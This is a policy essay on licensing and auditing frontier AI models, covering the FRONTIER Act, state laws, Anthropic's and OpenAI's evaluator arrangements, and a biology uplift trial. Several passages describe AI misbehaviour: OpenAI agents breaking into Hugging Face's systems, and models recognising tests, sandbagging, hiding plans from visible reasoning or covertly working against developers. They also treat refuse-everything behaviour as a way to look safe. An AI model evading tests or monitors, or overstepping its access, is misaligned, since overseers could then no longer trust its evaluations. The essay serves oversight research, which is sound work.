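Obernolte and Trahan first released the licensing scheme in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft was 269 pages long and also dealt with jobs, fraud and free speech (Hendrix, 2026). The sponsors asked for comments on 4 June and introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. The FRONTIER Act keeps much of the draft's wording on verifiers, but several changes affect what the government would approve.

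| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | The director of CAISI | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Which developers need one | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | Those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| What the verifier examines | Compliance and adequacy | Adequacy |
| What the official must find about the plan | It is adequate for each category of catastrophic risk | It is adequate for catastrophic risk as a whole |
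| A failure the verifier had warned about | The verifier loses its licence | The verifier can keep its licence |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

Replacing separate risk categories with a single overall judgement could change the verdict on a model. The June draft had three categories: help with weapons, harmful acts without human oversight, and escape from human control. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 10 units and the risk in each category counts as 4 units of harm. If the verifier compares the benefits with each risk separately, the model passes each time. If the verifier adds the risks together, the model fails, because 12 is more than 10. The July wording is better in this respect, since a society that releases the model bears all three risks at once.

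The June wording had the advantage of requiring officials to make a separate finding on each category, so they would have noticed if a plan had excellent tests for weapons but almost nothing on escape from control. Such a gap would be easier to overlook under the July bill. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring both an adequate method for every category and an overall verdict.

The draft would also have let the director require a plan to include anything else needed to keep risk acceptable, and revoke a licence on any finding that a verifier couldn't do its job. The July bill drops both provisions, which makes licensing more predictable for applicants but leaves the Under Secretary less able to respond to unforeseen weaknesses.

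The U.S. House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July, and neither had acted on it by early September. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the rewritten text was still unreleased. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, is drafting a rival bill on testing and auditing, according to Broadband Breakfast. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in regulating frontier models but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

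### A value judgement inside the method

The bill requires that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but verifiers can't judge this with biology and computer science alone. Suppose a model would save 300 lives a year by speeding up drug research, but each year has a one-in-10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people, which averages 100 deaths a year. A verifier that compares only the averages would clear the model.

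A second verifier might accept all of those figures and still reject the model. A million deaths at once would overwhelm hospitals and might bring down governments, so this verifier counts each death in a catastrophe five times. The weighted risk is then 500, above the benefit of 300. The bill doesn't specify which weighting to use. If the Under Secretary approved both plans, the developer could choose the one under which its model passed.

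The verifiers would also need to agree on what to compare the model with. The bill's exclusion for information that is already available doesn't count other AI models as a source, so a developer couldn't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives them too. The bill has no matching rule for benefits. If an existing model already saves 280 of the 300 lives, a verifier could credit the new one with either 300 or 20. If the new model's risk is 100 lives, its benefits would outweigh its risk under the first figure but not the second.

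More troublingly, a very beneficial model could pass with poor safeguards. Suppose the same developer could halve the risk of a pandemic by spending $1 million on a better filter. Under the bill, the verifier should recommend only what is necessary to make the model's risk acceptable, and the filter isn't necessary because the model already passes under the first verifier's method. By contrast, British workplace safety law generally requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. A similar rule for AI would require the filter, whatever the model's benefits.

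It would make sense to take these choices away from verifiers. The Under Secretary could use the minimum requirements to state how much extra weight a catastrophe should get, which benefits count, and how certain a verifier must be before it clears a model. People outside the industry could comment on a proposed rule, whereas they can't comment on a calculation in a company's confidential plan. Verifiers would still compete on how to estimate the risk, where their expertise is most useful. Fathom praises the bill for holding everyone to one public standard, but each verifier could apply its own standard until someone settles how to weigh risks and benefits.

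### Could an official truthfully find a plan adequate?

Taken literally, the finding the Under Secretary must make is very demanding. A verifier doesn't build the model or control its release, and can't force the developer to follow its advice. Even with a perfect plan, a verifier could only find that a model was unacceptable, not ensure that it became acceptable.

No realistic method is perfect. In the earlier example of a danger score with a 10-point scatter and a threshold of 50, the auditor passed 16% of unacceptable models. If one model in 20 is unacceptable, about one in every 100 that the auditor clears will be unacceptable. That may be a very good record, perhaps the best available, but it doesn't ensure that every cleared model has an acceptable risk. Nobody has reliable error rates for real methods, so an official couldn't say what share of cleared models is unacceptable.

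The finding would also have to cover models that don't exist yet. A verifier licensed in 2027 might assess a system in 2029 with abilities that none of the verifier's original tests measured. The bill therefore requires each plan to include a method for keeping the tests up to date, but the Under Secretary would have to judge the adequacy of that method in advance too, which in effect means vouching for the verifier's ability to devise good tests later.

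An official who took the wording of the adequacy test literally might refuse every application. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year after the first licence is granted to a verifier with capacity to take on work. If no licence were granted, that requirement would never begin, and the most powerful models would have no compulsory adequacy assessment. The June draft counted the deadline from when the bill became law, but developers might then have had to hire licensed verifiers before there were any.

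An Under Secretary would probably read "adequate" to mean "as good as can reasonably be expected". That would be defensible as policy, but the public might take the licence as an assurance that cleared models were safe. It would be more honest for Congress to ask only for a finding that the plan uses the best available methods for each listed risk, states their known error rates, and explains what the verifier will do when the evidence is inconclusive. An official could check each of those claims and publish the reasons for accepting it.

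Information from inside the companies would help officials discover when they had been wrong. An employee might know, for instance, that the developer gave a verifier a weaker version of the model. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that any member of the public could use the bill's confidential channel, but that employees who did so would not be protected from being fired. Both criticisms have some merit. The channel is for critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control, and the bill doesn't list misleading a verifier as one. The June draft included detailed protections against retaliation, but the sponsors left them out in July.

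### Rewards for leniency and for strictness

Under the bill, the developer would choose its own licensed verifier and presumably pay it. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and make verifiers disclose their sources of funding. The bill forbids developers to make payment for the separate compliance audits depend on the result. It has no equivalent ban for adequacy assessments, so the Under Secretary would have to add one by regulation. The bill also does not require developers to change verifiers after a certain time, and it does not let the government assign verifiers.

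A verifier may be lenient to keep a client or strict to protect its licence. Suppose it makes $20 million a year from a developer and thinks a harsh report would create a 30% chance of losing a year's business. The expected cost of that report is $6 million. Suppose also that a lenient report would create a 2% chance that the Under Secretary later discovers the failure and revokes a licence worth $100 million, for an expected cost of $2 million. The lenient report would have the lower expected cost as long as the chance of discovery stayed below 6%.

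The threat of revocation would therefore work only if officials found mistakes fairly often, and most false passes would never cause a visible disaster. Fathom argues that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes. For catastrophic risk, that accountability would depend mainly on the number and quality of the extra assessments the Under Secretary ordered. More back-checks would be enough to fix the figures above, without changing the penalty.

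A very severe penalty can also be hard to use. If only three verifiers held licences, revoking one might leave a large developer with nobody able to assess its models. An official might then avoid any finding that required revocation. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a temporary ban on new clients, would be easier to impose. The June draft referred to a power to suspend or discipline verifiers. The July bill allows for rules on corrective action but specifies no penalty for a verifier lighter than losing its licence.

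The exception for failures the verifier had warned about corrects an unfairness in the June draft, under which a verifier could have lost its licence because a developer ignored good advice. But it also rewards a verifier for recording every weakness it can imagine. If a report lists 80 problems and one of them later causes harm, the verifier can cite its warning, although the developer may have had no way to tell which of the 80 mattered. Requiring verifiers to rank their concerns and say which ones make the risk unacceptable would make this tactic less useful.

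Under the bill, a verifier could not lose its licence simply for being too strict, though one that rejected harmless models could lose clients. Whether verifiers were too lenient or too strict would therefore depend on whether they feared losing clients more than losing their licence. The two pressures might balance, but the bill provides no way to measure or adjust that balance.

### What an approved audit is worth in court

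Lawsuits could also discourage careless audits, but the bill would bar most suits against verifiers. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over losses caused by a catastrophic risk that materialised in a model it had assessed. The one exception is for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Nobody could sue the verifier over property damage. A verifier that had followed its obligations and all applicable federal rules and recommendations could not, as a matter of law, be guilty of wilful misconduct.

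The sponsors took the definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The June draft copied that law so closely that it would have required people harmed by AI to describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the injured person. The July bill removes that passage but keeps the protection.

A good argument for some immunity is that competent organisations might refuse to do the work without it. A pandemic or a failed power grid could cause losses thousands of times greater than a verifier's annual fees, and insurers probably wouldn't cover them in full. But the immunity covers only claims that arise from a catastrophe, so it wouldn't block a developer's claim that a mistaken report cost it six months of sales. Unless their contract prevented it, the developer might be able to sue the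 verifier over a false fail, while the victims of a false pass generally couldn't sue. This gives verifiers another reason to be lenient.

Developers would get no such protection and could still be sued under general state laws, which the bill leaves in place. A developer could offer a favourable assessment as evidence that it had taken reasonable care, which under ordinary negligence law would help its case but not settle it. An unfavourable report could be very damaging, particularly if the developer had rejected its recommendations. The bill would make the developer publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days, so victims would know that it existed. The threat of such lawsuits may give developers a stronger reason to follow a verifier's advice than any of the bill's fines.

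### California's SB 813

California considered giving developers the legal protection that the FRONTIER Act does not provide. In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 813, under which the state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would have submitted a plan for auditing models and reducing risks with its application, much as a verifier would under the federal bill. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have helped the developer defend itself in court.

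This protection gives companies a reason to seek certification without legally requiring it. It also makes the approval of methods far more important. Suppose a private body uses a weak test and clears a model that later helps a criminal shut down a hospital. The certificate would make it harder for the patients to prove that the developer had been careless, even though they had no part in choosing the audit. The error would have let the model through and also weakened a check on the developer. A state that offers this protection should therefore demand much stronger evidence that the methods work than a state that treats an audit only as useful information.

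A later version of SB 813 moved closer to direct government control by having a commission write two tiers of standards. Under the law that California finally enacted in September 2026, auditors can choose whether to seek designation, the state's form of approval. The law will therefore influence their methods only as far as they and their clients value the designation. Developers might want a designated auditor to reassure customers or insurers. If they don't, an auditor could find it cheaper to work without the designation than to meet the state's requirements.

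After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert group. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), also supported third-party assessments and legal protection for independent researchers who test models in good faith. Those measures would let more people examine a model and publish their findings, which a regulator could use to check the work of approved auditors. The regulator would still have to decide how much evidence was enough to call a model's risk acceptable.

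## Auditors choose their methods without approval

Some people would let each auditor decide how to examine a frontier AI model and explain its choices in public, with no official approving the plan first. Under licensing, an official has to judge the plan before anyone has used it, and they doubt that officials can do this well yet for frontier AI.

### The case for leaving methods open

Evaluating frontier AI is a young field. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Framework* that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". An official who had to approve methods now would have few past results to go by, and might refuse a good new test because it was unfamiliar.

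Approval would also take time. Given the FRONTIER Act's deadlines for writing licensing rules and hiring verifiers, mandatory assessments might not begin until more than 18 months after the bill became law. Anthropic proposes that developers engage an outside evaluator within six months. Models change so much in a year that imperfect audits during that time may be much better than none.

Auditors who work differently will also miss different things. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same new danger, and any method has a one-in-five chance of missing it. If all five auditors use one approved method, there is a 20% chance that every audit misses the danger. If they use five unrelated methods, that chance falls to about 0.03%. But the expected number of misses is one in both cases, and the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through rises from 20% to 67%. Variety makes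 it much more likely that somebody discovers the danger, but it protects the public from all five models only if that auditor tells the others in time for them to look again.

This approach therefore depends on auditors publishing their reasoning. In the invented trial described earlier, 12 of 60 volunteers succeeded with a model's help and 6 of 60 without it. An auditor who reports only that the model made "no significant difference" gives readers nothing to check. If the auditor publishes the numbers, any statistician can see that the trial didn't rule out an improvement of 20 percentage points, and a rival auditor can repeat it with 500 volunteers. This works less well for the most dangerous subjects, because an auditor can't publish questions about how to rescue a failed nerve-agent synthesis. Outsiders would see the model's score without knowing whether the questions were any good.

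### Rules that leave methods alone

A government can leave methods to auditors and still regulate almost everything else about an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does this. From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the requirement as the first of its kind, with no equivalent in the California and New York laws it compares.

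The developer must give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though it can forbid note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must show that it is competent, including through experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Its report must describe its methods, list the information it reviewed and name the people who did the work.

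Each of these rules makes a poor method easier to spot, but none of them forbids one.

Redactions can also limit what outsiders spot. In Illinois, the developer can redact the published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and can make the same redactions in the copies it must send to the state. The FRONTIER Act would allow similar redactions in its compliance audits, but its general rule on redactions would also require the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The federal rule is better suited to a system that relies on disclosure, because at least one official could read the methods redacted from the public version.

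### Anthropic's June framework

Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would start from the developer's own account of the danger. Every six months, the developer would publish a risk report on biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. The report would cover what the developer's models can do, how those abilities could lead to a catastrophe, which safeguards are in use and how much risk remains. An evaluator with no financial interest in the company would get the unredacted report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions, and would then publish a review.

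The evaluator would choose the review's methods but would have to address whether the report gave enough information, whether its analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether the evaluator disagreed with any key claim, especially about the overall level of risk. Suppose a developer concludes from a question set that its model gives amateurs no meaningful help with pathogens. Under the framework, an evaluator could write harder questions, have biologists spend a week with the model, or argue that no question set could support the conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has already reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public version (METR, 2026).

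A reviewer who starts from the developer's report can easily find errors in its argument but may not think of a danger that the argument never mentions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of only checking the approach a company has selected. This would reduce the problem.

Anthropic recommends that governments publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing and build an agency that might eventually replace private evaluators. Under one of the enforcement options it lists, an agency could seek fines or block new releases if the evaluator wasn't sufficiently independent or qualified, had too little time or access, or found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could also act if the developer itself found such a risk.

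But one suggested safeguard against government overreach would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. If an evaluator mistakenly gave a clean report, the agency could then be unable to act. Officials could object that an evaluator was unqualified, but not that a qualified evaluator had used a bad test. A government that doesn't approve methods in advance has more reason to keep the power to challenge a verdict afterwards.

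### The draft bill and its critics

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. The draft had no licensing process through which officials could vet an evaluator's competence or methods.

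Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would. But in comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock called licensing the "bare minimum" needed to prevent a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Bullock also noted that the draft gave officials almost no power to make rules, so they could have done little to fix the problem later. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would have overridden state rules on third-party audits, which could have displaced the Illinois requirement before the first audit took place.

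Bullock saw some sense in limiting the executive's powers, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. An official who licenses auditors could refuse one whose findings might help an unpopular company. But Congress could keep licences and reduce that danger by listing narrow grounds for refusal and letting rejected auditors appeal to a court.

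Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded within days. Mowshowitz quotes his response in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the company would soon propose requirements for evaluators and was still considering how to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. Anthropic would also make it clearer that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. The requirements Anthropic planned to propose might or might not include a licence.

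Mowshowitz thought the reply missed the main problem, and pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A judge deciding whether to halt a model would then depend on evidence from methods that no official had examined. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft.

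### A few words in the law

When legislators leave methods open, they usually put the standard into a short phrase that somebody else has to interpret.

| Rule | What the outsider examines | Words on method | Who decides what they mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | The auditor, then the state attorney general and the courts |
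| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Compliance with the developer's own framework | "generally accepted auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods" | The auditor, then federal or state attorneys general and the courts |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Dangers of the model itself | "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations | The developer and evaluator, then the European Commission |
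| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Whether safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable | "every element" of the plan must be "adequate" | The Under Secretary, in advance |

Under both American compliance rules, the auditor can go ahead without any official agreeing that its methods are generally accepted. A dispute would reach the government only afterwards. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. attorney general could sue, as could state attorneys general who had opted to receive reports under it.

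The federal bill places the duty to use accepted methods on the auditor, but the fines fall on developers. If a developer hired a qualified auditor in good faith and the auditor did sloppy work, it isn't clear whom the government could fine. The Under Secretary would have the more modest power to prescribe approaches and formats for the reports, and might use it to make auditors state the size of every trial and the threshold they applied, without approving either.

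The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the riskiest general-purpose models. Developers who sign it promise scientifically rigorous, state-of-the-art evaluations, including, in most cases, some by independent outside evaluators. The developers choose both the outside evaluators and the tests. They can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they have made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. The second exception suggests that the drafters expected a shortage of qualified evaluators.

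Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act separately requires developers of these models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission decides whether they have done so, and can test a model itself under Article 92.

"State of the art" can be a stricter standard than "generally accepted". If one team invents a much better way of drawing out a model's hacking ability, its technique may be state of the art within weeks, but most auditors may take a year to adopt it. Until then, an auditor in Illinois could defend the older, easier test as accepted practice. Developers face more pressure to keep up under the European standard, but they are also less certain what it requires.

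### Grading how deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would indicate how much confidence an audit deserves without prescribing its tests. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can assess little beyond a particular system. At Level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company.

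At level 3, auditors would take still less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet, and the researchers call for pilot projects and research to make both feasible.

A developer might give an auditor a log in which a model refuses every request for help with a weapon. At level 1, the auditor might have to assume that the log is complete. At level 2, the auditor might interview the engineers and compare the log with other internal records. At level 4, it would have to establish that nobody had deleted the worst entries.

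The grade would show how much the company could have hidden, but not whether the auditor's requests were clever enough to get past the model's safeguards. Two auditors could both work at level 2 and reach opposite verdicts because they used different tests. A government could therefore require a certain level by law without approving methods, but it would still need another way to find out whether the tests were good.

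Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process in which auditors choose the specific methods and can widen the scope when problems emerge. Each finding would come with its assumptions and would lapse if one of them no longer held, for instance because the developer had changed the model.

They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Officials would then have some influence over quality without reviewing every auditor's plan. This arrangement could work well if the body re-examined finished audits, since a weak test is easier to recognise from its results than from a general description.

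### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic later promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Their agreements are an early test of how much freedom auditors get when no law sets the terms.

METR got the best terms. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

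Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) describes an information barrier between the METR team at Anthropic and its colleagues. The barrier protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's work against the full evidence.

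Anthropic plans three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access but, like METR, can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier get a narrow task and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It can choose its own methods, but Anthropic could block publication of a result it disliked.

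OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

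Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms. Six people will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit what readers can check.

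Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had failed for a week, Apollo would need logs or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report the failure, though it could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it limits Apollo's choice of methods in practice by making interviews much less useful.

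In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the scope of the agreements. Von Arx said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI responded that assessors could ask to speak to staff it hadn't approved in advance, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

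OpenAI says it wants "diverse expertise and approaches", and its four assessors work in very different ways. Different methods help catch mistakes only when assessors apply them to the same danger. Apollo and METR will both look at monitoring, so one might notice a problem that the other misses. But if Goodfire misinterprets a model's internal workings, Transluce's review of OpenAI's test suite may never reveal the mistake. OpenAI chose both the assessors and their initial subjects, so it has a large influence over how much their work overlaps.

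### Does "generally accepted" mean anything?

One objection to the American wording is that auditors can't follow accepted practice in a field that has none. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, testified that there were no recognised standards, certified auditors or methodologies for frontier AI audits, according to the blog anintent. Anthropic and OpenAI partly agree. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. OpenAI told public radio much the same.

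The objection is overstated for compliance audits. The company in the earlier example promised to put 200 biology questions to every new model and hold back any that got more than 80% right. An auditor would ask for the raw answers, mark a sample of them again, confirm that the company had tested the version it released, and look for models missing from the records. Auditors in other industries routinely do this kind of work, with written standards for gathering evidence, choosing samples and keeping records.

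The phrase gives much less guidance when a framework promises something like "we will rigorously assess biological risk". The auditor must then decide what counts as rigorous, and the profession hasn't settled how many volunteers a trial needs or whether to demand proof of danger or proof of safety. A developer could exploit this by writing vague promises, although the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks would let officials require specific ones.

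"Generally accepted" would mean almost nothing for an adequacy assessment, which may be why the FRONTIER Act requires an approved plan for those assessments instead. The objection applies more to Anthropic's draft bill than to the Illinois Act, because evaluators under the draft bill would judge the danger itself without a licence or an approved plan.

A vague standard can become specific over time. In 1941 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring auditors of company accounts to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards", but the accounting profession didn't adopt a written set until 1948. Legislators may not need to wait for a field to mature before they refer to its standards, and the reference can encourage practitioners to write them.

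AI auditing is starting from a weaker position, though. By 1941 accountants had audited companies for a great many clients. Frontier AI has few evaluators and even fewer clients, and the Institute for Security and Technology found that most of the assessor institutions OpenAI's June blueprint relies on don't exist yet. If "generally accepted" comes to mean whatever the existing evaluators usually do, developers will have a large say in what it means, because they decide which evaluators get work and on what terms.

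If nobody knows which test works best, a government official has no better basis for approving one than an auditor has for choosing one. A legislature could still decide how much risk is acceptable and who has the burden of proof, and leave the choice of tests to auditors. It could also require any auditor who departs from a published method to name that method and explain the departure, so that critics could judge whether the auditor's test was better or just easier.

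## Are today's methods reliable enough to approve?

Evaluators know more about which tests work for some dangers than for others. They can measure fairly directly whether a model can break into a computer network. It is harder to measure whether the model would help an amateur make a virus, and hardest to work out whether it would act against its developer. A government that approved all of an auditor's methods at once would be vouching for some that are much better founded than others.

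### What an approver would need to know

Before approving a method, an official should ask whether it measures the risk it is meant to measure, whether a second team would get the same result, whether it draws out everything the model can do, and whether it still works when the model detects that it is being tested.

Safety tests can easily measure the wrong thing. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* says Anthropic warns other developers about tests that count how often a model refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score well on such a test while failing people who need help. Likewise, a model that refuses every question about viruses would look very safe, but an auditor applying the FRONTIER Act's standard would also have to count the vaccine research it failed to help. Anthropic also warns against relying on single questions. People coax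 dangerous information out of a model gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may reveal it by the fifth.

Results can also be hard to reproduce. Anthropic notes that scores can change when evaluators switch from multiple-choice to open questions, or reorder the answer choices. It recommends that evaluators document their settings, report statistical uncertainty and check AI graders against human experts. If a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 10 are dangerous, and an AI grader wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 500 false alarms. A team with a slightly different grader could report a very different total. An official could check for this problem fairly easily by giving two teams the same model and instructions.

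Two teams can agree and still both underestimate a model if neither draws out its full ability. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, better tools or more attempts. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company thought its elicitation was too poor to give it much confidence in the result, and it had no alternative test. Mowshowitz would assume that future models have the ability. That is a reasonable rule for a very dangerous ability, but an approver who applied it to every ability would restrict harmless models whenever the tests were poor.

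Test recognition is harder to deal with, because more testing doesn't help. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in all of those. Evaluators will see it misbehave in 1% of tests, and running more tests will only make them more certain of the wrong figure. They could correct it if they knew how often the model recognised a test, but they may have no reliable way to find out. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

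Evaluators can check test records for signs that a model refused tasks or deliberately underperformed. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had an AI model check a random sample of 1,000 records from its tests of dangerous abilities. Even if this kind of check found nothing and the grader made no mistakes, the true rate of these behaviors could still be as high as about 0.3%. The grader also needs signs in the records to detect, and Mowshowitz doubts that a model clever enough to hide its abilities would keep mentioning its plan to do so in its visible reasoning.

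### Biology: expert scores and struggling beginners

Biology offers the best evidence on whether an easy-to-run test predicts the danger it stands in for. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest public trial of the question, examined whether this ability helps beginners in a real laboratory.

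The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use the models, but no laboratory training beyond safety. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions for reaching them, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

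The tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, and the people who judged success didn't know either.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, who had no AI models. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did show signs of a smaller benefit. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the internet group, and the gap was statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages. In an analysis done after the fact, the researchers pooled all the tasks and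 estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned many beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. For the main measure, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If they had doubled it, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would have required about 280 people in each group.

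An approver would also have to decide whether to set the limit in percentage points or as a ratio. The interval runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The auditor in the earlier invented trial, who wanted to rule out an improvement of 15 points, would therefore clear these models. An auditor who wanted to rule out a doubling would not, because so few people succeeded in either group that even a doubling would add less than 7 points and fall within the interval. The ratio seems the better guide to the danger, because doubling the success rate of would-be attackers doubles the number who succeed, however few there were before.

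The result is much weaker evidence about newer models. Hong and colleagues found that the models in the trial often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly step. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but those requests were no more likely to be correct. A later model might not make these mistakes, and because participants had to complete all three steps, removing one obstacle could matter a lot. Other obstacles might last longer because the work takes manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Researchers would have to repeat the trial to find out which kind of obstacle matters more now.

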